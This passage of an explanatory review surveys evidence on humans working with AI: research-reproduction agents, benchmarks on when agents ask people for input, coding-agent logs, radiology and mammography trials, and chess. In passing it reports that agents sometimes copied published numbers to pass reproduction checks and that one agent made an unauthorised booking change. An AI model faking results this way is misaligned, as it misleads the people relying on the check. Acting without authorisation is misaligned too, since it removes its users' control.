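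Kohler and colleagues traced the largest share of discrepancies to papers that didn't describe their methods precisely enough. In one case, the data used the code 200 for Democrats but the paper didn't say so, and one agent guessed 100. An AI made these attributions, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 they checked, so the exact shares are uncertain. But *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes the same problem in another study, where agents had to guess at four undocumented choices about the data. The authors' archived code settled all four. A human checker without that code would have had to guess too, so in these cases the original author is the person who can add something.

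### Finding errors

A study with a coding error can reproduce perfectly, so finding errors is a separate test from rerunning code. AI-led teams missed major errors, but AI has improved quickly at this too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of known errors in policy evaluation papers AI systems could detect. The best systems found about 30% in early 2025 and about 83% by February 2026. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

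The 99% comes from the part of the benchmark with a single error to find, and it doesn't count false alarms. The benchmark also has no human score to compare with the experiment's 1.70 major errors per team. Still, a weakness that looked serious in 2024 is now much less serious.

Human reviewers can still be useful when AI is better at detecting errors, if the two notice different things. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of statistical projects caught errors that human reviewers had missed, including bugs that silently corrupted calculations and reported numbers that didn't match the submitted code. The AI and human comments overlapped little. In the earlier model, low overlap makes a sound second opinion valuable. A second AI may add less than a human reviewer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors coincided so often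 that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

Current agents can also be misled about what counts as success. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Without the article, both agents recognised this every time. With the article, Claude Code was right 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because they sometimes copied the published numbers. When the agents were also told to find the approach that best matched the article, Claude Code was right 70% of the time and Codex 60%. Access to the article alone seems to explain Claude Code's decline, while Codex's came mostly with the instruction, though ten tasks are too few to be sure.

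### When nobody would check otherwise

Brodeur and colleagues argue that even a 37% reproduction rate could be useful where cost or scale rules out human review. Without AI, most published work would realistically go unchecked. Reproducing a study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, and the American Economic Association spends about $750 per article on data checks. According to *PaperRepro* (2026), one project needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 papers.

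The experiment didn't show a saving, because each AI-led team used about three researchers and took longer than the other teams. The argument for a saving depends on agents that run without people.

Suppose a journal has 1,000 old papers, of which 600 are reproducible, and an agent that never clears an irreproducible one. If the agent succeeds on 37% of the reproducible papers, it clears 222 and leaves 778. Almost half of those 778 are reproducible, so a failure is only weak evidence against a paper. At 78%, the rate Claude Code achieved on whole papers, the agent clears 468, and only a quarter of the remaining 532 are reproducible. A journal with money for a few human checks could then choose much better which papers to check. The first pass can also be done without AI. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) describes a conventional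 program that attempts the same job and spares people a manual check when it succeeds.

The assumption that the agent never passes a bad paper matters a great deal, and it would be false if the agent copied numbers from the article. Kohler and colleagues saw agents copy results in early trials, so they hid the published results from the agent and compared the numbers afterwards.

AI can already check papers on a scale that would be impractical for people. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow on 4,452 sets of data and code from five economics journals. Checking that many would take about 14,000 researchers if each paper needed as many people as in the 110-paper project. The workflow also tested how sensitive 1,908 of the articles were to small changes in the data. In 963 of them, removing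 a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

The check flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Some may be serious mistakes and others trivial mismatches, and experts could need a great deal of time to sort through them. Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, propose running such checks at publication instead of years later. Authors would then be easier to reach and could explain undocumented choices while they still remember making them.

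## AI agents with and without a person to ask

An agent reproducing a paper has to guess at an undocumented choice if it can't ask the author. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to have someone to ask by giving AI agents the same tasks with and without a person. A language model played the person.

### Clarification, feedback and control

Wu and colleagues divide human input into three channels according to what it changes:

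- Clarification supplies missing or ambiguous information that the agent needs to do the task.
- Feedback judges or corrects something the agent has already produced, such as a plan or a draft.
- Control settles whether an action goes ahead, in what form and who performs it. The person can approve an action, veto it or take over.

The same words can belong to different channels, depending on their effect. "Don't send that" is control if it stops a message from going out, while "that's too informal" is feedback on the draft. The agent can also start the exchange. Asking which account to use is a request for clarification, while asking the person to log in counts as control because it hands over an action.

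Wu and colleagues show three runs of an airline task in which a customer asks to move a booking to the cheapest flights a day later. The customer also wants economy class and has particular flights in mind, but doesn't say so in the request.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full automation | Looks up the booking, keeps the original business cabin and makes the change | Wrong cabin, unauthorised change |
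| Equal partnership | Asks about cabin and flights, confirms its choice, then asks permission to change the booking | Correct and authorised |
| More human initiative | Does the same with more questions, and asks permission even to read the booking | Correct and authorised, with 50% more turns |

The agent working alone made two mistakes that need different remedies. Writing "economy" in the request could have prevented the first, but the agent would still have lacked permission for the change.

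### Full automation against equal partnership

HAS-Bench contains 397 tasks in six domains: retail, telecom and airline customer service; coding; research proposals; and bargaining. Wu and colleagues adapted the tasks from existing benchmarks by adding simulated people with their own roles, permissions and private information. They tested five models, mainly at two levels of the five-level Human Agency Scale: full automation, where the agent couldn't contact anyone, and equal partnership, where it could use all three channels and the simulated person mostly waited for it to ask.

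Equal partnership raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points on average, with each model and domain weighted equally. The table shows each model's average change across all six domains and its success rates in three of them, first alone and then with the simulated person.

| Model | Average change | Coding | Research | Airline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | +16.9 points | 39.1% → 52.2% | 13.3% → 66.7% | 16.1% → 9.7% |
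| GPT-4.1-mini | +13.7 | 36.5% → 44.3% | 6.7% → 40.0% | 3.2% → 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.9 | 26.1% → 52.2% | 0% → 0% | 6.5% → 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.5 | 20.0% → 28.7% | 20.0% → 20.0% | 12.9% → 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | 1.7% → 1.7% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

GPT-4.1's gain on research is large even for a set of only 30 tasks. Its 6.5-point fall on airline tasks is a difference of two tasks out of 31, which could easily be chance. The detailed figures imply that it solved two tasks it had failed alone and failed four of the five it had solved alone. With one run per task, some of those changes are probably variation between runs. But its average partial credit rose from 46.4% to 56.9%, so the conversations may have helped with parts of the tasks.

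Having a person available didn't help agents that didn't consult them or couldn't act on their answers. On research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 usually submitted a proposal with little human input, and none of its proposals met the standard. On Llama-3.1-8B's coding tasks, the simulated person contributed 41% of the steps, but the model was too weak to turn the help into working software.

Safety improved more than success. On 35 tasks that involved a sensitive action, such as changing a booking, the share without any unauthorised action rose by 26.9 points on average. Part of this gain comes from the definition of "unauthorised", because an agent under full automation cannot get approval. Every sensitive action it takes therefore counts as unauthorised, and it counts as safe only if it takes none.

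All five models are at least 18 months old and well behind those of late 2026. A current model would probably do better alone on the coding tasks, and it might also ask better questions. These results can't show whether having a person to ask would help a current model more or less than it helped these five.

### When extra input gets in the way

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on the coding and research tasks with a more active simulated person, who volunteered useful information at a fixed point in each task. The success rate rose further, from 52.2% to 63.5% on coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% on research.

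The extra initiative helped the agent solve 27 tasks it had failed under equal partnership, but it also made the agent fail 13 it had solved, which the averages don't show. On research tasks, the gains and losses were nearly equal, at eight and seven. An AI judge attributed seven of the 13 losses to input that came too early and six to redundant or distracting input. A real colleague who could see how the work was going might choose a better moment than a fixed turn, though people also interrupt at bad moments.

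The type of input mattered too. In another test with GPT-4.1, Wu and colleagues switched on one channel at a time. For tasks the agent had failed alone, the first five rows show the percentage it then solved. The last row shows the percentage of tasks without an unauthorised action.

| Why the task needs a person | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
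| Facts the agent can't see | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| Unstated requirements | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Several people to satisfy | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Work that needs repeated checking | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| A goal that changes | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |
| Sensitive actions | 51 | 54 | 100 | 97 |

The pattern is plausible. Clarification works best when the agent lacks information at the start, and feedback works best when there is a draft to correct. All three channels together beat the best single channel only when the goal changed. But the groups are small, and the 44% in the changed-goal row is probably four tasks out of nine. The first five rows also leave out any tasks that the agent solved alone but failed with help, so they overstate the net benefit.

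Wu and colleagues also gave the simulated people different personalities while keeping their goals and private information the same. GPT-4.1's success rate varied between personalities by 63 points on bargaining tasks and 33 on research tasks, but by only 6.5 on airline tasks.

### Is the benefit built in?

The main objection to HAS-Bench is that its designers made the person necessary. In 221 of the 397 tasks, the main reason for involving a person is that they hold facts or requirements missing from the request. Reviewers also rejected any task that an agent with the same information and permissions could complete identically without a person. In the terms of the earlier model, these choices make the marginal value of human input high. The 8.4-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how often agents need people. It is better evidence of how well agents use help when they need it, which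 varied enormously among the five models.

But real requests are often incomplete too. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software jobs worth at least $4,000 each on Upwork, a freelance site. The agent received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then wrote the software without further help. Two models also attempted the same tasks under two other conditions, one with no client and one with the complete requirements supplied at the start. The table shows the percentage of tasks where the software passed every test.

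| Model | No client | After questioning the client | Complete requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

These models are much more recent than those in HAS-Bench, but they still failed at most of their work when information was missing. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models that questioned the client, at 67%, but Li and colleagues didn't test it under the other two conditions.

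The low scores without a client probably exaggerate the problem. Some of the missing details are how to start the program and how to format its output. An agent that guessed these differently would fail the tests, even if a real client would have been happy with its program. Li and colleagues also chose jobs with at least 20 messages between client and freelancer, which favours requests that needed discussion.

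Both models did far better with a complete brief and nobody to ask (the last column) than with an incomplete brief and a client to question. The client helped by supplying information, and didn't need to stay involved once the agent had it.

Clients often can't write everything down at the start, though. In the original Upwork conversations, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later. Some gaps become visible only once work has begun. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with several pieces of information missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The model raised questions about 61% of these gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request.

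### Agents that don't ask

Even a 61% chance of noticing each gap is too low when one wrong guess spoils the result. If a task has four gaps and the agent notices each one independently, it will notice all four only about 14% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues tested four models on 300 programming and database tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The models solved between 67% and 91% of tasks with full information, but only between 1% and 39% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. Like HAS-Bench, this benchmark builds in a need for a person, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. An agent with perfect judgement could still have recovered the missing information by asking, but these agents mostly didn't. GPT-5.4 rarely asked, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on database tasks but often about the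 wrong things.

Other benchmarks found the same reluctance to ask. In *DeskCraft* (2026), which tests agents on professional desktop software, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 did worst on tasks where they needed to ask a question. They tended to commit to their first guess. *ProSoftArena* (2026) compared two ways of involving a person in work on a code editor. When the person could take over at will, the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL, a fairly weak model, rose from 6.7% to 66.7% on one level of task. Letting the agent ask for help achieved much less, mainly because it seldom asked.

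*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) comes close to a fair test of whether more autonomy is better, because it varied how many times an agent could fail before calling in an expert. The agent had to make tools in a game. For a wooden sword, which takes few steps, its success rate stayed at 100% with limits of up to five failures. For a stone pickaxe, success dropped sharply once the limit exceeded three. According to the paper, the agent can get into a state it can't recover from on a longer task, so late help may be useless.

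Agents can also ask too often, as when a customer had to approve a lookup. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a way for coding agents to ask only questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. With all four agents, the method balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than the other methods tested. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions, and it then solved more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on. Poor judgement about when to ask may therefore be temporary, but even a model that asked perfectly would need someone who knew the answer.

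### Real people instead of simulated ones

Simulated people can make agents look better than they are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite and volunteered more details, whereas a real customer might give only a first name and say they need help with a return.

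Wu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on which model simulated the person. On 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 gained between 11.7 and 25.0 points from equal partnership across four different simulators. The benefit doesn't depend on one simulator, but the check can't show that it would be as large with real people.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents working alone and with a person. The agents planned trips, analysed tables of data and wrote the related-work sections of research papers. When working together, the person and the agent could edit the same document and send messages at any time. In the test with real people, 99 participants completed 150 sessions with an agent running on GPT-4o. They preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work.

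This is better evidence than a simulation, especially for travel, where the result has to suit the traveller. However, the participants were judging work they had helped to produce, so they may have rated it generously. The autonomous agent also had only the original request, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with a more detailed one. Without a human-only score, the study can't establish synergy.

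The simulated tests were less favourable to collaboration. Agents working with a simulated person more often ran out of steps before delivering anything. The finished work was usually better, but not always. GPT-4o's score for data analysis fell from 0.408 when it worked alone to 0.311 in the basic collaborative version. Its score rose to 0.434 in an improved version, where the agent first decided whether to act, send a message or wait.

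Those scores cover only work that the teams delivered. Counting a missing result as zero changes the comparison:

| GPT-4o's task | Alone | Improved collaboration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planning | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Related work | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 0.40 | 0.39 |

By this calculation, collaboration improved results on only one of the three tasks. Real participants finished every session because they persisted until the work was done. Simulated people may therefore be too helpful and not persistent enough.

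Poor communication caused many of the difficulties, as it did in the block-delivery game. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the real sessions, such as agents working without telling the person what they were doing. The design of the workspace also mattered. When 20 professionals in each of two fields tried the same agent with and without strict turn-taking, 70% preferred working without turn-taking.

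### Coding agents in everyday use

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence from real users. It covers almost 18,000 coding sessions up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns and objected to their work, corrected it or reported a failure in another 45.7%. Much of the input that the agents could have asked for in advance apparently came afterwards, as complaints.

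Baumann and colleagues also compared sessions according to who wrote the code that developers finally saved to the project.

| Who wrote the code | Share of sessions | Median AI cost per 100 lines | Median time per 100 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 25.0% | $1.33 | 7.6 minutes |
| Person and agent | 33.9% | $0.92 | 5.5 minutes |
| Agent (at least 99%) | 41.1% | $2.71 | 10.7 minutes |

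Code written almost entirely by agents also introduced about 3.2 times as many security flaws per line as jointly written code. This is strong evidence for working together only if the sessions were otherwise similar. Developers chose how to work, and they may have left agents alone on different kinds of project or checked the results less carefully. The session times also don't show what else a developer got done while the agent was working. Agent-written sessions grew from under 20% of all sessions in February to over 50% in recent months, so many developers evidently find it worthwhile to let agents write the code.

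People seem to adjust their involvement to what is at stake. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 249,834 conversations with AI, found that users engaged more actively with the AI's output on high-stakes tasks, and that those conversations were nearly twice as long as those about trivial matters. This doesn't show that the extra involvement improved the work. In the coding logs, one of the most common problems among the 50 lowest-rated sessions was that the user interrupted the agent and ended the session before it had produced anything useful. Some of those users may have stopped a hopeless attempt early, and others one that was about to work.

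## Medical diagnosis and cancer screening

A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be pus, fluid or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely cause. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. A radiologist can read about the cough in the patient's notes, but an AI trained only on X-rays has just the image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured how much such notes help and tested whether radiologists could combine what they knew with an AI's predictions.

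### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read cases drawn from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. They always saw the X-ray. Depending on the part of the experiment, they also saw the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or nothing else. The AI, called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so a diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

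By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's estimate raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added useful information.

Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to their error on average, although it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. They also took 4% longer with the predictions. Gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but did harm when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist would have confidently, and usually correctly, ruled the disease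 out.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule would give it, close to what Kong and colleagues estimated for online workers on ChatBench. The radiologists also showed a form of correlation neglect, acting as if the AI's opinion and their own were independent even though both came from the same X-ray.

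The first mistake alone would still have left radiologists better off with the AI, because their estimates would have moved in the right direction, but not far enough. The second can move their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability. That looks like evidence of disease because it is higher than 10%. But a radiologist who has noticed the same faint shadow as the AI, and already estimated 40%, has no reason to go higher.

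### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, $10 for a radiologist's time and a range of possible costs for missing a disease. For cloudy patches, the AI should decide nearly everything if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should decide about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists did better than the AI on cases where it was unsure, and seeing its prediction on those cases made them worse. Where the AI was confident, its prediction helped them, but they still did worse than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

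That advice depends on radiologists making the two mistakes. If they combined the information perfectly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The radiologists received some training on the AI, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether longer experience would help.

Radiologists do change how they use AI with experience, though not necessarily for the better. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or started checking it less carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality depends on many things besides how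 scans are read.

Two of the X-ray researchers later directly tested dividing cases between people and AI, on a task outside medicine. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which online participants judged whether statements were true, using assessments from GPT-4o. The researchers measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence, used this to predict how five arrangements would perform, and then ran all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

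In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases where it was confident, and people who could see its assessment decided the rest. This beat full automation. Hiding the assessment from people made no detectable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases. In the same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people would still decide a substantial but much smaller share of the cases, and the best division would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

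### Doctors and language models

CheXpert gives only a probability, whereas a doctor can discuss a whole case with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know the source of each answer gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

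Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. Simply giving doctors access to GPT-4 hardly improved their scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The 92% comes from only three runs through the six cases. The researchers had refined the prompt for those runs, while the doctors had to write their own, so poor prompting is one possible explanation. Doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the trial tested none of these explanations.

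In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared two ways for doctors and AI to work together. They used the same kind of cases and scoring, with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. In one group, the AI went first, and doctors could use its analysis from the start. In the other, doctors wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the AI with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and comment on both views. A facilitator showed all the doctors how to enter a case.

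| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |

(Everett and colleagues give the AI's score as 87% in their results but 90% in their summary.)

Doctors clearly did better with AI than without it under both arrangements. The new working methods, or the demonstration, seem to have removed most of the gap between assisted doctors and the AI alone, though there was no sign of synergy. The remaining gap wasn't statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

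The order made little difference to the total score, but doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first (interval 1.1 to 16). One possible reason is that when the AI went second, it echoed the doctor and so had less to add. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports the same problem in models from several companies, where sharing a doctor's reasoning could make the AI's later advice better or worse.

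Most later results show that AI helps doctors, but there is little evidence that doctors improve on the AI's performance. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a follow-up to the 2024 trial, tested 92 doctors on how they would manage a patient's care, where there is often no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews these trials, they also took longer and didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors became substantially more accurate whether they consulted the AI during their reasoning or afterwards.

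The form of the advice can matter more than its timing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which doctors with AI advice did better overall than those without. But a plain answer raised accuracy by only 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, and neither gain was statistically significant.

The average benefit of AI to doctors may be somewhat overstated. *AI Consilium* notes that pooled analyses from 2026 favour doctors with AI over doctors alone on several measures, but publication bias is a substantial risk. It also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, even when the AI showed visually what its advice was based on.

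### Who reads a mammogram

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Most scans are normal and radiologists are in short supply, so programmes have a strong reason to automate some of the reading. Two very large studies have tested different ways of using AI, and radiologists still read every scan in both.

In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI. Lund University explains that the AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, but no woman got a result from the AI alone.

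*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of about 462,000 women that kept two radiologists for every scan. The AI showed radiologists a result only when its confidence was high. It tagged 57% of scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert asking for a second look, but only after a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. It showed no result for the rest. This fits the chest X-ray findings, where the harm came from uncertain predictions.

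| | MASAI (AI v standard) | PRAIM (AI v standard) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists per scan with AI | One or two | Two |
| Who got AI | Random assignment | Radiologists chose for each scan |
| Cancers detected | 29% more | 6.7 v 5.7 per 1,000 women (17.6% more) |
| False alarms | 1.5% of women without cancer in both groups | Recalls 37.4 v 38.3 per 1,000 women |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | No direct comparison |
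| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 v 1.76 per 1,000 women | Not yet reported |

(A recall means asking a woman back for more tests, and most recalled women turn out not to have cancer.)

ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises the earlier analyses that produced MASAI's workload and detection figures. Detection figures alone can mislead, because the extra cancers found at screening may include some that would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test of what the readers missed. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report that the rate of these cancers in MASAI was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Roughly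 82 women had such cancers in the AI group, compared with 93 in the standard double reading group.

ecancer, an oncology news site, reported the 12% as a reduction that AI had achieved. The trial doesn't establish that. It was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it passed. The share of all cancers that screening caught did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Cutting the reading by almost half without losing accuracy is a good result even if the number of cancers between screenings didn't fall.

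PRAIM's evidence is weaker because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the scans tagged as normal in the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the adjustment. Also, much of the increase was in cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, some of which might never have become dangerous.

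The alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts on scans they had judged unsuspicious. They changed their minds in 1,077 cases and found 204 cancers. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how often they were right to do so.

In a third arrangement, AI replaces the second radiologist and people settle the disagreements. A British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), simulated this with Google's system and past scans from about 116,000 women. Reading time fell by 32%, even though 60% more scans needed an extra reading to settle a disagreement. Cancer detection before that extra reading rose by about 18%.

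Adding the final step, human arbitration, made the result less impressive. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers judged the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration in a sample of 50,000 women. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its correct warnings about cancers that doctors found only later. After arbitration, using AI as the second reader was no worse than using two human readers. Like the radiologists reading chest X-rays, the readers added information but lost some of the AI's.

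### Leaving some scans to the AI

The PRAIM results suggest that a screening programme could stop sending radiologists the scans that AI tags as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. Recalls would have been 15% lower than with standard reading, and cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every scan with AI support.

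In the AI group, 154,891 scans were tagged normal. With two readers each, these scans took about 310,000 readings, which led to 1,905 recalls and the detection of 20 cancers. About one in 95 of these recalled women had cancer, compared with about one in six of the other women recalled in the AI group. In terms of the earlier model, human input on these scans had a positive but small marginal value, and it came with many false alarms.

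However, those 20 cancers may understate what a radiologist can add. The AI also assessed the comparison group's scans, without showing anyone the results. Among the 107,164 scans it would have tagged as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers, or one in about 4,300 scans. In the group where radiologists could see the tag, they found one in about 7,700. We would expect this difference if radiologists looked less carefully at scans already labelled normal. But it is only just statistically significant on a simple calculation, and it may reflect which scans radiologists chose to read with AI. Neither figure includes cancers that everyone missed.

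Changing equipment could also make a safe arrangement unsafe. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used images from about 2016 to set its threshold for recalling a woman. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked scans by risk about as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited the scans. Newer X-ray machines were part of the reason, and changes in the women screened and in the radiologists' habits may have contributed.

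The researchers noticed within about two weeks and changed the threshold, which brought the rates down to 6.7% and 10%. If the AI had instead started clearing scans it should have flagged, the change would have been much harder to notice than a sudden rise in recalls, because the whole eight-week test found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women and a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. A programme that left normal-looking scans to the AI could guard against this by having radiologists read a random sample of them, though cancers are so rare among these scans that the sample would have to be large.

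Rare diseases raise a different problem. CheXpert's training data had labels for 14 common findings. The model could correctly rule out all 14 with high confidence in a patient who had something else, so its confidence is not a safe way to decide which patients need a doctor. But people aren't always better at diagnosing rare diseases. *RareLens* (2026) describes a language model built for rare diseases, which many doctors seldom or never see. The model substantially improved doctors' performance, but doctors using it still did worse than the model alone.

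The written cases in the language model trials make AI alone look more capable than it would be in a clinic. Clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients, chosen the tests and summarised the findings. Goh and colleagues also left out exceedingly rare diseases. They made the cases a little harder by replacing telltale medical terms with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash", but a person still had to notice the rash and describe it. GPT-4's 92% measures how well it reasoned from facts that people had collected, which is an important part of diagnosis but not all of it. Goh and colleagues warn against taking the result as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

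Mammograms need much less preparation of this kind, because screening staff take the same four views of nearly every woman. Google's system couldn't process scans with missing or extra views, or those of women with breast implants. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, about 7% of women needed a second human reader because the AI couldn't read their scans.

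## Chess, forecasting and mathematics

Radiologists who read the mammograms that AI had tagged as normal still found a few cancers. In chess, people no longer seem to contribute even that much. A grandmaster who overrules a current chess program will nearly always choose a worse move. Chess is the usual example of a field where full automation works best, and in 2026 forecasting and mathematics moved quickly in the same direction.

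### Human-computer chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he tried Advanced Chess, in which both players may consult a computer during the game. He and Veselin Topalov drew their six-game match 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov attributed the draw to the computers, which cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. No computer played alone, so the match can't show whether either player and computer together were stronger than the computer by itself.

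A freestyle tournament in 2005 came closer to testing that, because people and computers could enter in any combination. Hydra, a chess supercomputer that beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ the same year, was eliminated early. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran several engines on three ordinary computers and were good at deciding which positions to examine. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method could beat a strong computer, and could also beat strong players with a worse method.

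The deciding matches had only a few games, and nobody entered the winners' engines on their own, so the apparent synergy may not be real. The same problem affects a later figure, popularized by the writer Kevin Kelly, from a 2014 freestyle event in which human-computer teams won 53 games and engines alone won 42. The teams may have had better hardware or weaker opponents.

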